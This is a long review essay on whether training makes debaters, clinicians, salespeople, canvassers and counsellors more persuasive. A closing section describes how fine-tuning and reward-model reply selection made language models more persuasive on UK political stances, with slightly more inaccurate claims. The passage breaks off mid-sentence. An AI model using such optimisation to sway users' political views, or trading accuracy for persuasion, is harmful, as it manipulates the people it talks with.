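Competitive debating seems to be the most natural training in persuasion that schools offer. Some of the best evidence comes from Boston, where *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-Going* (Schueler and Larned, 2023) compared the same pupils' results in years when they did and did not debate. Debating was associated with a gain of 0.13 standard deviations in English test scores, mostly in analytical skills. Debaters also seemed more likely to finish school and go on to further study.

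Following the same pupils over time controls for fixed differences between those who join a debate team and those who don't, but pupils may join in a year when they are becoming more interested in school anyway. Even if debating caused the whole gain, reading scores and graduation rates don't measure persuasiveness. Preparing for a debate involves a lot of difficult reading, which could raise pupils' English scores without making them better at changing minds. The results are a good reason to fund a debate team, but they provide little evidence about whether its members could persuade a neighbour to vote differently.

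Universities also teach persuasion directly, but evaluations of that teaching can be much weaker. *Persuasion Wars* (2007) describes an exercise for 29 MBA students on a five-week course about social influence. Each week, teams had about half an hour to prepare a persuasion attempt using techniques from that week's reading. The teacher chose unfamiliar tasks because students already know what a car advertisement should look like but may have to think about one for a bidet. Classmates could then attack each team's strategy, and they voted for a winner.

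The students rated the course 6.38 out of 7, compared with an average of 5.89 for the school's other MBA courses that term. Nine months later, 21 of them answered a survey and mostly agreed that the exercise had been useful and fun. But the teacher did not measure how persuasive the students were before or after the course, and had no comparison group, so the evaluation does not show whether they improved.

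The weekly votes couldn't have filled the gap. Students voted on how persuasive they thought each attempt would be for its intended audience, but the teacher also told them to consider whether the team had applied the techniques correctly and ethically. A team could therefore win by showing that it knew the techniques. Comparing the first week's votes with the last week's wouldn't have shown whether the class had improved either, because the class had the same number of votes to share out each week.

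### Debaters who persuade themselves

Practising persuasion can also change the persuader's own mind. Laboratory studies have found that people who have to defend a position tend to move towards it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) tested for this effect among experienced debaters at four international competitions. Organisers there assign each team a side at random and give it 15 minutes to prepare. Any difference in belief between the two sides must therefore come from the assignment or from chance.

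The researchers surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries just before they spoke and again after the debate. The debaters judged how likely factual statements were to be true, and could win money for accurate answers. Each statement, if true, would help one side. For a motion regretting the introduction of free movement in the European Union, for example, the statement was that more than 35% of British people in a survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. The debaters also predicted which side would win the same debate in other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion.

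Fifteen minutes of preparation made debaters more inclined to believe facts that suited their side and more confident that their side had the stronger case. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence from the charity choices was weak. On average, the effects were about a fifth as large as those in laboratory studies, perhaps because laboratory researchers choose particularly divisive topics or because studies with small effects are less likely to be published.

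After an hour of hearing the other side, the debaters could list more opposing arguments than before, but the gap between the two sides stayed about the same. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. Schwardmann and colleagues attribute part of the effect to debaters spending more effort on finding arguments for their own side as they prepare, and then failing to allow for this when they judge which side is stronger.

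The surveys ended with each debate, so they don't show whether the new beliefs lasted. A debater who argues both sides of a question on the same day may end up with roughly the same beliefs as before. A canvasser or salesperson who rehearses the same case for months doesn't have to argue the other side, so their beliefs could plausibly shift further.

Self-persuasion may even help debaters perform well, since judges gave higher scores to those whose beliefs happened to be closer to their assigned side. More experienced and successful debaters changed their factual beliefs less, but they became just as overconfident in their side's case as everyone else.

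## Does training persuaders change what their audiences do?

Courses in charisma and argument can change how trainees speak and write, but few studies of these courses recorded whether audiences then acted differently. Medicine and sales offer better evidence because vaccination registers and company accounts record what patients and customers did, and researchers can randomly choose which clinics or sales teams to train. Political canvassing trials have good data on voters' attitudes, but they have mostly tested a kind of conversation rather than the training canvassers received.

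### Announcing a vaccine or discussing it

HPV is a common virus that can cause cancer, and US guidelines recommend vaccinating children against it at 11 or 12. Many clinicians recommend the vaccine hesitantly, late or not at all, partly because they expect an awkward conversation about sex, according to The Communication Initiative's *Announcements Versus Conversations to Improve HPV Vaccination Coverage*.

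Brewer, Hall and colleagues (2017), in *Announcements versus conversations to improve HPV vaccination coverage*, tested two ways of raising HPV vaccination with parents. They randomly assigned 30 clinics in North Carolina to three groups of ten. Staff in one group learned to make announcements, staff in another learned to start conversations, and the third group received no training. A physician visited each trained clinic for an hour. Staff in both trained groups heard the evidence on the vaccine, learned a routine for answering parents' worries, wrote their own short script and practised it with a colleague.

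The two groups' training differed only in the approach it recommended. Clinicians in the announcement group learned to tell parents that the child was due for three vaccines that day, with HPV in the middle of the list, and to discuss it further only if the parent raised a concern. Those in the conversation group learned to introduce the three vaccines, explain their benefits and invite questions before recommending them.

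Over six months, the share of 11- and 12-year-olds who had started HPV vaccination rose by 5.4 percentage points more in the announcement clinics than in the untrained ones (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.7). The conversation clinics did not differ detectably from the untrained ones. Neither training made a difference for patients aged 13 to 17.

The data covered 17,173 younger patients, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had only about ten clinics. *A Systematic Review of Interventions to Improve HPV Vaccination Coverage* rates the certainty of this evidence as very low, because of imprecision and a risk of bias. Comparing each training with no training also doesn't directly test whether announcements work better than conversations.

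Malo, Hall and colleagues (2018), in *Why is announcement training more effective than conversation training*, surveyed the 83 trained clinicians who prescribed vaccines. A month after the session, each group reported using the approach it had learned more often than the other group did. Both groups had also become more confident about recommending the vaccine. On a six-point index of how strongly and promptly they said they recommended it, the conversation group rose from 4.7 to 5.3 and the announcement group from 5.2 to 5.3. The announcement group had less room to improve, but judging the courses by this index would have favored conversation training, which had no detectable effect on vaccination.

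Clinicians who had learned to make announcements were more likely to report that the approach saved them time, and Malo and colleagues suspect that this led them to use it more often. If so, some of the gain came from clinicians mentioning the vaccine to parents who would already have agreed if asked. An announcement gives no reasons, so a parent who accepts it hasn't necessarily changed their mind. Announcements may also work by making vaccination seem the normal choice, which is a form of influence but takes little skill in argument.

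### Later trials of vaccination training

*Coaching and Communication Training for HPV Vaccination* (Gilkey, Grabert and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger trial, with 267 clinics. One group of clinics was taught the announcement approach over Zoom. Another had an in-person coaching session, in which health department staff showed clinics their own vaccination rates and helped them plan improvements. A third group was due to receive both, and a control group learned about a different vaccine.

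After a year, 15.5% of the initially unvaccinated 11- and 12-year-olds at the control clinics had started HPV vaccination. The figure was 0.5 points lower with communication training alone (confidence interval −1.2 to 0.3), 1.5 points higher with coaching alone, and 3.8 points higher in the group offered both. Communication training may be less effective over Zoom, or the first trial may have overestimated its effect.

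The combined group's result may overstate how much communication training helps clinics that also get coaching. Only 17 of the 85 clinics in that group completed the training, and those 17 gained 8.2 points over the control group. If the clinics were roughly equal in size, the other 68 must have gained about 2.7 points from coaching alone, well above the 1.5 points in the group assigned only to coaching. About half of the combined group's advantage over the coaching-only group would then have nothing to do with communication training. The 17 clinics may also have been unusually keen, which could explain some of the rest.

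Gilkey and colleagues randomly assigned clinics to groups before recruiting them. Only 33 clinics joined the group offered communication training, compared with 90 in the coaching group, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Other trials have had better results. *Communicating effectively with patients about vaccination*, a review, describes a 2021 trial by Szilagyi and colleagues in which clinicians took three online modules and received weekly encouragement. The share of adolescents starting HPV vaccination was 3.4 percentage points higher in their practices than in the comparison practices. Missed opportunities, meaning visits at which a patient could have had a first dose but didn't, also fell. That drop is consistent with trained clinicians offering the vaccine more often, but it could also come from persuading more parents at each visit.

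*The potential population‐based impact of an HPV vaccination intervention in Colorado* reports a gain of 9.5 points in HPV vaccination from a trial with 16 practices. The practices that received training also received fact sheets, a website for parents, pictures of diseases caused by HPV and a decision aid, so the training may account for only part of the gain.

*Clinician Communication Training to Increase Human Papillomavirus Vaccination Uptake* (Chandeying and Thongseiratch, 2024) combined six randomised trials and estimated that training increased uptake by an average of 5.2%, or 9.1% for approaches that presume parents will accept vaccination. The second figure is well above the result of either trial that tested announcement training alone, so programmes that included more than announcements may be raising it. *Multilevel Targets for Promoting Pediatric HPV Vaccination*, which also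 covers studies without random assignment, found that programmes aimed at clinicians were associated with better vaccination rates in only four of 17 studies.

### Patients who are harder to persuade

Most parents don't oppose vaccines, so average uptake can rise without anyone persuading a sceptic. In *Tiered Clinician Vaccine Communication Strategy to Improve Childhood Vaccine Uptake*, Opel, Robinson and colleagues (2025) followed only the children of parents who had expressed negative attitudes to vaccines. Clinicians at 12 of 24 clinics learned to open with an announcement and, if a parent resisted, to switch to motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out people's own reasons for changing. They took an online module, an in-person course and two refreshers.

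The researchers measured how far behind schedule the children were on eight vaccines by the age of 19 months. The training made no detectable difference, but the estimate was compatible with anything from about 30% less delay to about 60% more. The researchers found that children's results were more alike within each clinic than expected, and calculated that a reliable test would have needed 62 clinics.

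Children in Washington State whose clinics received the training were more likely to get every dose on time (30% versus 17%), but those in Colorado were not (16% versus 19%). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is only weak evidence that the training works in some places.

The largest of these trials, reported in *A Cluster Randomized Trial of a Vaccination Communication Educational Intervention* (Seal, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026), also found no significant effect. It included ten health care facilities for US military veterans, five of which offered training based on motivational interviewing. 1,575 staff took part in online sessions lasting from ten minutes to two hours, but few came to the optional monthly practice sessions.

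The researchers then checked whether 338,718 patients received a COVID-19 vaccine during the year. About 39% of patients were vaccinated at the facilities with training and 34% at the others, but once the researchers adjusted for differences between the facilities and their patients, the gap could easily have been due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a vaccination rate roughly 3 percentage points lower with training to one roughly 10 points higher. Adding more patients would have done little to narrow it, since the researchers had randomised only ten facilities.

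Seal and colleagues point out that training leads to a vaccination only if the facility runs the sessions well, staff attend them and use the method skilfully with patients, and the patient agrees. The researchers did not measure whether staff used what they had learned. When the trial began, nearly 80% of the patients had already completed their first course of COVID-19 vaccine, and many of the rest had probably decided against it.

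### Sales advice from a colleague

The clearest gains from training come from a call centre selling television, phone and internet services. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2020), agents at the 75th percentile brought in about 48% more revenue per call than those at the 25th. The gap was just as wide among longer-serving agents, which suggests that time in the job had not taught everyone what the best sellers knew. Agents couldn't pick easy customers, because the phone system sent each call to a random available agent.

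The researchers gave 653 agents randomly chosen partners for four weeks and randomly divided their managers' teams into four groups. In the first group, agents filled in a worksheet about their difficulties, met their partner to ask for advice, and wrote the advice down. Those who handed in the worksheet could have a free lunch with their partner later in the week. In the second group, pairs competed for weekly prizes worth about $50 by raising their joint revenue per call. The third group had both the meetings and the prizes, and the fourth had partners but no meetings or prizes.

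During the four weeks, the meetings raised revenue per call by 24% and the prizes raised it by 13%. The effect of the prizes then disappeared, but twenty weeks after the experiment ended, agents who had attended the meetings, with or without prizes, still sold 18% to 21% more than the control groups. The researchers infer that the prizes made agents try harder for a while, whereas the meetings taught them something. In their later article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Saouma, Stanton and colleagues give a more cautious average gain of over 15%.

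The main obstacle to sharing knowledge seems to have been asking for help. One agent said that an "intimidation factor" had kept her from approaching colleagues, and that the meetings gave her an excuse to talk to one of the company's best sellers. Sales team leaders, by contrast, had expected the prizes to work by giving good sellers a reason to share what they knew.

Weak sellers paired with strong ones gained the most. Strong sellers improved when paired with another strong seller and did no worse when paired with a weak one. This pattern is hard to explain if the benefit came only from reflecting on one's own calls or enjoying the attention.

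Between 72% and 82% of the worksheets contained specific advice, such as what to mention when pitching a bundle of services, how to handle a credit check or when to offer a discount. Others contained only encouragement, such as "be confident". Agents who wrote down specific advice had the largest lasting gains, although they may also have differed from the other agents in other ways.

Some of this advice was about persuasion, but some was about products and procedures. An agent who knows which package a caller qualifies for will sell more without being any more convincing. Of the agents, 32% attributed the top sellers' success to understanding and responding to customers' needs, 29% to a better sales process, including how to overcome objections, and 29% to knowledge of the products.

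### AI sales coaches

By 2020, many companies were turning to AI for coaching that human managers used to provide (Weingarden, 2020, *Press Release From the Journal of Marketing*). *Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2021) compared the two in randomised field experiments. The AI coach's advantage over a human manager was largest for middle-ranked agents and smaller for those at the top and bottom.

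This differs from the call centre, where the weakest sellers gained most from a strong colleague. Weak sellers may struggle to use a long list of corrections from software, while a colleague can pick out the one that matters. But the two experiments can't show whether this explains the difference, because one measured the benefit of extra advice and the other compared two kinds of coach.

Companies can also combine AI and human coaches. *Coaching Sales Agents?* (Luo, Qin and colleagues, 2020), a summary for managers, reports that doing so raised productivity and advises against giving the same AI coach to an entire workforce.

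### What deep canvassers learn

Deep canvassing is a way of talking to voters about divisive subjects such as immigration or transgender rights. *Deep Canvassing Primer*, a guide for campaigners by Fleischer, Keating and colleagues, describes it as a candid, two-way conversation. The canvasser asks for the voter's opinion, listens without judging, encourages the voter to talk about relevant experiences, and shares a personal story.

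Training focuses on listening and asking questions that bring out these stories. Canvassers often rehearse in role play, watch recordings of earlier conversations and spend a day following someone more experienced. They keep receiving training and feedback while they work. These conversations require much more judgement than announcing a vaccine, because the canvasser has to respond to whatever story the voter tells.

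The first well-known study of the method was retracted over falsified data. According to an article on downes.ca, Broockman and Kalla then ran a new experiment and showed in 2016 that a ten-minute conversation could reduce prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

Most trials compare voters who had a deep canvassing conversation with voters who had no conversation on the subject. *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?*, for example, describes a placebo-controlled experiment about prisons and policing. This design can show whether the conversation changes attitudes, but not how much the canvassers' training contributed. An untrained volunteer with the same questions might have done as well, or might have started an argument with the voter.

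In one experiment on attitudes to unauthorised immigrants, conversations that contained only arguments had no detectable effect on voters. Otherwise identical conversations that also included the non-judgemental exchange of stories made voters' attitudes less exclusionary for at least four months. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, which would be 2 points on a 0–100 scale if voters' answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. Two further experiments on attitudes towards transgender people had similar results, and the three together involved 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters.

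The comparison with arguments alone is good evidence that exchanging stories matters. It doesn't test the training, because the researchers varied what canvassers did in the conversation, not whether they had taken a course. A trial that randomised the course itself seems feasible. In May 2021, two organisations launched the Deep Canvass Institute to teach the method to volunteers on a large scale (People's Action Institute, *Deep Canvass Institute 2021 2023 Impact Report*). A programme like this could make a randomly chosen half of its applicants wait for the course.

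### Persuading better, knowing more or asking more often

Narrow training has the better record so far. The announcement approach is essentially an opening line that clinicians can use with their next patient, and the call-centre advice covered particular products and recurring problems. The two trials that taught motivational interviewing to reach reluctant or late-stage patients found no overall effect, but their listeners were also harder to persuade, so the difficulty of the method may not explain this. Narrow training doesn't always work either, given the result of teaching announcements over Zoom. None of these trials tested trainees on a new subject, where a tip about one company's credit checks would be little help.

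Sales agents also had the best chance to learn from results. A weekly report compared their revenue per call with the rest of the sales floor's, so an agent who tried a colleague's tip could soon see whether sales improved. The control groups received these reports too, so feedback alone can't explain the gain, but it may have helped agents keep the advice that worked. Clinicians at least see whether a parent agrees to a vaccine, but canvassers rarely learn whether they changed anyone's mind.

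Deep canvassing provides the most direct evidence of people changing their minds, but we don't know how much training contributes. In the sales and vaccination trials, researchers did randomise the training, and some of it changed what people did. It is unclear how much of that change came from greater persuasive skill. In sales, researchers could test agents' product knowledge before and after the meetings and see how much of the extra revenue any gain in knowledge explains. In clinics, recordings would show how often staff raised the vaccine and, separately, how often a parent who hesitated went on to agree. Opel and colleagues planned to film some visits to check whether clinicians were using the method, but the pandemic kept the research staff out of the clinics.

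## What do practice, feedback and coaching each add?

The call-centre meetings and vaccination courses combined instruction, rehearsal and advice, so their results can't show which of these mattered. Researchers can find out by giving one of them to some trainees but not others, but they have rarely done this for persuasion itself. Most experiments of this kind have tested training in counselling or empathic conversation, where people also have to adapt what they say to a listener.

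Practice means making repeated attempts, and feedback is information about how an attempt went. In coaching, someone also discusses the attempt with the trainee, demonstrates an alternative and has them try again.

Practice alone may not be enough to make people more persuasive. *A Randomized Trial of Methods to Help Clinicians Learn Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, Yahne and colleagues, 2004) repeats an old comparison between ordinary clinical work and learning golf in dense fog. Golfers can feel the club hit the ball but can't see where it lands, so after years of practice they may have a smooth, reliable swing that sends every ball in the wrong direction. Similarly, persuaders who never learn whether their listeners changed their minds may assume they are improving because the pitch comes more easily.

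### Practice with and without feedback

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested practice on 94 people with less than a year's counselling experience. Everyone held three typed conversations with patients played by a language model: ten minutes at the start, twenty minutes of practice and ten minutes at the end. Some trainees, chosen at random, also got feedback during practice from a second model, which was trained on comments in the style of experienced supervisors. It pointed out what was good or lacking in each of the trainee's messages and suggested better wording.

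Automatic classifiers then measured the share of each trainee's messages that showed strong empathy. It fell by 9.6 percentage points among trainees who only practised and rose by 5.4 points among those who also received feedback, a difference of 15 points (d = 0.72).

Part of the fall in empathy may be due to the patients rather than the practice, because everyone met the three patients in the same order and the last was less open about feelings. The comparison between the groups is still fair, because both faced the same patients. By the end, trainees with feedback also asked better questions and reflected patients' words back to them more, but their lead over the other group on these skills could easily be chance.

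Practice alone may have taught trainees to make fewer inappropriate suggestions, since both groups cut them by a similar amount (5.9 and 5.5 points). The researchers had told the simulated patients to resist advice, so trainees could see when it failed. But the patients reacted the same way to empathetic and unempathetic messages, so trainees could not see any benefit from empathy. If this explanation is right, people learn from practice only what the listener visibly reacts to. Real listeners may give worse signals than simulated ones. One participant remarked that most people would soon praise a suggestion just to end the discussion.

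Trainees who only practised also became more confident about their listening skills. On average, they went from underrating themselves by 12 percentile points to overrating themselves by 6, although this change did not differ detectably from the other group's.

The classifiers were trained on the same collection of annotated conversations as the feedback model, so trainees who followed the feedback would tend to score well even if a real patient would have noticed no difference.

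### Ninety seconds of advice or a personal coach

A larger experiment also found that practice alone does very little. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 American adults hold 2,904 typed conversations. In each, a language model played someone with a problem such as a lost job or a parent's death, and the participant offered support for about four minutes.

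The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group went straight from each conversation to the next. Another watched two videos by a human communication coach, 92 seconds in total. People in the third group received comments from an AI coach that had access to their conversations, and they could ask it questions. The fourth group had both the videos and the AI coach.

A language model scored each conversation on six behaviours. Asking people to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing understanding raised the score, while giving unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing feelings lowered it. Kumar and colleagues counted an improvement as reliable if it was too large to be normal variation between one person's conversations.

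| Help between conversations | Reliably improved | Average gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | – |
| Videos | 9.0% | 0.55 |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.98 |
| Videos and AI coach | 26.3% | 1.26 |

The percentages understate the videos' effect. A minute and a half of general advice produced more than half the average gain from a personal coach, but fewer people met the threshold for reliable improvement.

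The AI coach's comments also included general advice about which behaviours to use and which to avoid. Some of the coach's effect may therefore have come from this advice rather than from feedback on the person's own conversation. The videos partly control for this, though they were short and may have left things out.

People in this experiment were poor judges of their own performance. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scoring model rated only 9% as having done so effectively. Self-ratings had almost no relation to the scores. This may be why practice alone achieved so little, since people who think they are already doing well have no reason to change.

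GPT-4o coached the participants on six behaviours and scored them on the same six. To check the scores, Kumar and colleagues asked 150 other people to read pairs of conversations and choose the one that would make someone feel more heard. When the scores differed by five points, readers preferred the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time, but at a difference of one point they did little better than chance. Participants coached by the AI gained about 2.9 points on average. The researchers say an observer would prefer the trained response about two-thirds of the time, but their statistical model implies closer to 58%.

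These readers were also judging how someone else would feel. Nobody in the experiment had a real problem to discuss. The whole session took about 20 minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains lasted.

### Counsellors after a two-day workshop

The longest-running evidence on human coaches comes from motivational interviewing, a method of drawing out people's own reasons for change, which was taught in two of the vaccination trials. Its practitioners try not to argue with clients, but they usually hope clients will, for example, drink less or stop taking drugs, so the method counts as persuasion in the broad sense.

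Miller and colleagues randomly assigned 140 professionals who treated addiction to five groups. Four groups attended a two-day workshop. Afterward, one group received written feedback that compared recordings of their sessions with expert standards. Another had up to six half-hour coaching calls, each including a role play. A third had both feedback and coaching, and the fourth had no further help for eight months. The fifth group studied a manual and videos on their own while waiting for the workshop.

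Coders used a seven-point scale to rate how well each counsellor followed the spirit of the method, with 5 counting as proficient. In interviews with actors, the workshop-only group rose from 3.3 to 4.6 the morning after the workshop. Four months later, with real clients, it scored 4.1, the same as counsellors who had only the manual and videos. Average scores at four months were 5.1 with feedback, 5.0 with coaching and 5.4 with both.

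These figures suggest that either feedback or coaching can preserve what a workshop teaches, but they are less reliable than they look. Only 14 of the 24 workshop-only counsellors sent in a recording at four months. The four trained groups also did not differ detectably across all six measures of skill together. The trial therefore can't show whether coaching is better than written feedback, or whether both are better than one. Counsellors chose which session to send in, so the recordings show what they could do at their best.

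The trained counsellors improved mainly by dropping bad habits. They confronted clients less and gave fewer of the other replies that the method discourages, but they did not use recommended replies, such as reflective listening, detectably more often. Kumar and colleagues' participants also gave less unwanted advice after training. Part of learning to influence others may be learning when to hold back.

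### How quickly the skills fade

*Sustaining motivational interviewing* (Schwalbe, Oh and Zweben, 2014) combined 21 papers covering 987 staff in ordinary services. Training improved their skills by an average of 0.76 standard deviations. Staff who received no further feedback or coaching lost 0.30 standard deviations over the next six months, about two-fifths of the gain, while those who did receive it lost nothing on average.

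Three or four sessions over six months were enough to maintain skills. Skills improved by a further 0.19 in programmes with at least five hours of follow-up and declined slightly in those with less. However, these are mostly comparisons between different studies, and the six-month figure for workshops alone comes from only four groups of trainees. Programmes with fewer dropouts also had better results, so some of the apparent benefit of follow-up could be due to keener staff or better-run services.

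*An evaluation of workshop training in motivational interviewing* (2004) tested 22 clinicians two months after a two-day workshop. Their skills had slipped since the end of the workshop but were still better than before it.

Trained skills don't always fade, though. Beckman, Forsberg and colleagues (2017), in *The dissemination of motivational interviewing in Swedish county councils*, randomly assigned 174 practitioners to a workshop alone or a workshop followed by six phone sessions with a supervisor, one a month. The supervised group made larger gains, but skills generally held up for six months in both groups. Only 15% of those invited agreed to take part, and such volunteers may have kept practising without a supervisor.

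The supervised group recorded five extra interviews with actors, so its advantage may have come partly from more practice. The coders also knew which group each person was in. Despite the extra help, most participants in Beckman and colleagues' trial did not reach even the beginner's standard of proficiency.

Other intensive programmes have had similar trouble. *Fidelity of a Motivational Interviewing Intervention for Improving Return to Work* reports that most of the social insurance caseworkers it studied did not reach good competence despite six days of training and continuing supervision. *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review for vets, describes a six-month course for Swedish dairy vets with 36 hours of workshops and feedback on recorded consultations. Only 29% of the vets reached moderate competence, and they did not maintain their gains without continued support.

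Long-term supervision may do better. In *Clinician acquisition and retention of Motivational Interviewing skills*, Forsberg, Forsberg and colleagues (2010) followed counsellors on a Swedish helpline for smokers. The counsellors' average skill improved over two and a half years of supervision, but the study included only three of them and had no unsupervised counsellors for comparison.

### Did the clients change too?

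Miller and colleagues also counted clients' statements in favour of change and signs of resistance. Four months after the workshop, only the counsellors who had received both feedback and coaching had clients who responded detectably better than at the start. This result comes from 18 counsellors and compares them with their own earlier sessions, not with the other groups.

What clients say in a session only weakly predicts what they do later. *A meta-analysis of motivational interviewing process* found a correlation of 0.11 between how closely counsellors followed the method and how much of their clients' talk favoured change, and a correlation of 0.16 between that talk and a later reduction in risky behaviour. If counsellors' skill affected behaviour only through this kind of talk, skill and behaviour would have a correlation of about 0.02 (0.11 × 0.16). Skill may also work in other ways,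 but these figures give little reason to assume that better-trained counsellors will have much healthier clients.

Direct evidence on patient outcomes is mixed. *A systematic review of evidence-based practice implementation in drug and alcohol settings* found positive results for patients in eight studies (40%), across several kinds of therapy. One study of a cheaper way to supervise motivational interviewing found no change in patients' substance use.

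### Learning to negotiate from examples

Negotiation research suggests that examples can help more than explanations. *Learning Negotiation Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) compared experience alone with four kinds of training: learning principles, finding out what the other side had wanted, comparing example cases, and watching skilled negotiators. Only comparing cases and watching negotiators led to detectably better deals for both sides. Those who watched negotiators improved most but were least able to explain what they had learned.

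Finding out what the other side wanted shows negotiators what they missed, but not how to discover it next time. An example gives them something to copy. However, negotiators can reach a better joint deal without persuading anyone, by finding a trade both sides already want.

### When listeners keep saying no

*On Being Influenced While Trying to Persuade* (Prislin, Boyle and colleagues, 2011) studied feedback in persuasion itself. In its first experiment, 155 students played political candidates and argued for their positions on ten issues. Three actors playing voters agreed or disagreed according to a script, whatever the candidate said. Coders who could not see the voters' reactions rated the clarity and strength of the arguments from 0 to 4.

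Between the fifth and tenth issues, ratings fell from 2.00 to 1.32 for candidates who faced constant rejection, and rose from 1.97 to 2.58 for those who were rejected at first but then won a majority. Losing early support lowered ratings from 2.63 to 1.87, while constant support made no clear difference.

In a second experiment, students campaigned in the same way and then wrote a blog post for a new audience. Readers said how far they agreed with the post and whether they would vote for its author. On a score that combined readers' answers with coders' ratings, posts by students who had met constant rejection scored 1.07, against 2.63 for those who had won voters over. Prislin and colleagues did not measure readers' opinions beforehand, so the score isn't a direct measure of attitude change, but it comes closer than coders' ratings alone.

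The voters followed a script, so the candidates could not learn from their reactions which arguments worked. The reactions probably affected the candidates' confidence or effort instead. Feedback from real outcomes can both teach people what works and affect their confidence or effort. On ChangeMyView, where only about 3.5% of attempts succeed, the discouragement might well outweigh anything a beginner learns. Criticism from a coach can also discourage people. One of Louie and colleagues' trainees, who was criticized for six replies out of seven, felt that nothing would ever be right.

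### From counselling to persuasion

In the more successful programmes, trainees got comments on their own attempts and specific suggestions for what to do instead. Louie and colleagues' feedback included alternative wordings, Miller and colleagues' coaches used role play, and the call-centre agents got tips from a colleague. Where skills lasted, trainees had often kept getting help for months.

However, most of this feedback was about whether trainees were following a recommended method, so it could only be as useful as the method. Persuasion has no equally well-established method. O'Keefe and Hoeken found that even message designs that work better on average don't reliably work better in a new case. A coach who teaches the wrong method could therefore change trainees' habits without making them more persuasive.

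The counselling results probably apply best to deep canvassing, which also relies on listening and open questions. They are less relevant to a debate or a sales pitch, where the listener may want facts or a better offer. Even in deep canvassing, the voter may not want to talk, whereas counselling clients have often come for help.

Outcome feedback doesn't require a list, but one person's results are too noisy to learn from quickly. The elite debaters' coaching included this feedback and still produced only an uncertain gain. An organisation could pool results from thousands of conversations, identify replies that work across many persuaders, and coach people to use them. To test this coaching, researchers would need to randomly assign persuaders to it and measure their listeners' opinions on issues it had not covered.

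## Which training methods make a language model more persuasive to people?

Developers can train a language model on the results of thousands of conversations at once. The largest test of this is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. Training models to imitate successful conversations made no detectable difference to their persuasiveness. Using a reward model to choose each reply made some models much more persuasive and others only slightly more so.

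### How the experiments worked

The researchers ran three experiments with 42,357 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. The total of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once.

Each participant rated how far they agreed with a political stance before and after chatting with a language model. One stance was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Persuasive chats lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A control group chatted about something unrelated, such as dogs or working from home. The researchers randomly chose the stance, the model, how it was trained and which of eight approaches it was instructed to take, such as using facts or telling stories.

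The first experiment, which supplied the training data, covered 707 stances and used 13 models with no special training in persuasion. The second tested the training methods on two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion weights, which anyone can download and change. The researchers first fine-tuned both on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that even the versions without persuasion training could hold a discussion and follow an instruction to persuade.

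Each Llama model came in four versions: one with no persuasion training, one with SFT, one with the reward model and one with both. About 1,600 people talked to each version of the small model and about 3,200 to each version of the large one. The second and third experiments also tested the reward model on commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

### Copying successful conversations

To choose examples for SFT, the researchers first excluded conversations with any model that was less persuasive in conversation than GPT-4o was with a single written message. They then predicted each remaining listener's final attitude score from the issue, the listener's starting attitude and personal details such as age and politics. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the listener's final score exceeded the prediction by the most, trained the Llama models on 9,270 of them and set aside the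 other 1,032 for checking.

This raised the average persuasive effect by only 0.26 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.17 to 0.69).

One likely reason is that a listener who moves further than expected may have heard a good argument or may just have been easy to persuade. The published standard errors imply that final attitudes within the same group had a standard deviation of about 15 points, even after adjusting for listeners' initial attitudes. If differences in the quality of the conversations changed attitudes by a standard deviation of 3 points, which is a guess, then the correlation between a conversation's quality and the gap between its listener's final and expected attitudes would be only about 0.2 (3 ÷ 15).

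The top quarter of a bell curve averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen conversations would be about 3 × 0.2 × 1.27 ≈ 0.8 points better than average. Even a model that imitated them perfectly would outperform the average persuader in the collection by no more than that.

The large Llama model also had no better persuader to copy. Most of the examples came from GPT-4o, whose effect in the first experiment was 8.4 points, compared with 8.7 for the large Llama and 5.2 for the small one. The small model therefore had more to learn. In the second experiment, SFT increased the small model's effect from 5.9 to 6.7 points and the large model's from 7.6 to 7.8. The small model's gain fits this explanation, but it could also be due to chance.

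### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers trained on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They trained it to predict, from the conversation up to each turn, how persuaded the listener would be at the end.

The model also had to predict the listener's next message, whether the listener would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. The researchers cared only about the first prediction. They added the others to make the model less likely to fit quirks found only in the training conversations.

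In a live conversation, the persuader wrote 12 candidate replies to each message from the listener, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model scored them, and the listener saw only the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-k selection, used an ordinary model to write the replies and a trained model to choose among them.

Across the two Llama models, the reward model raised the persuasive effect by 2.32 points (95% confidence interval 1.89 to 2.75), from a baseline of 7.3. Combining it with SFT added almost nothing. The small model reached 9.1 points with both methods and 9.0 with the reward model alone, and the large one reached 9.9 and 9.8. (The reward model also slightly increased the number of factual claims and the share that were inaccurate.)

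Both methods learned from the same experiment, but the reward model could make better use of it. SFT trained the persuader only on conversations that seemed to have worked. The reward model also learned from failures and from how far each listener's opinion moved, so it could learn what distinguished successful conversations from failed ones. With tens of thousands of conversations, the peculiarities of individual listeners should largely average out.

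### Where the "51%" comes from

The paper's abstract gives the benefit of post-training as "as much as 51%". That figure fits the result for the small Llama model, which had the largest relative gain of any model in the study:

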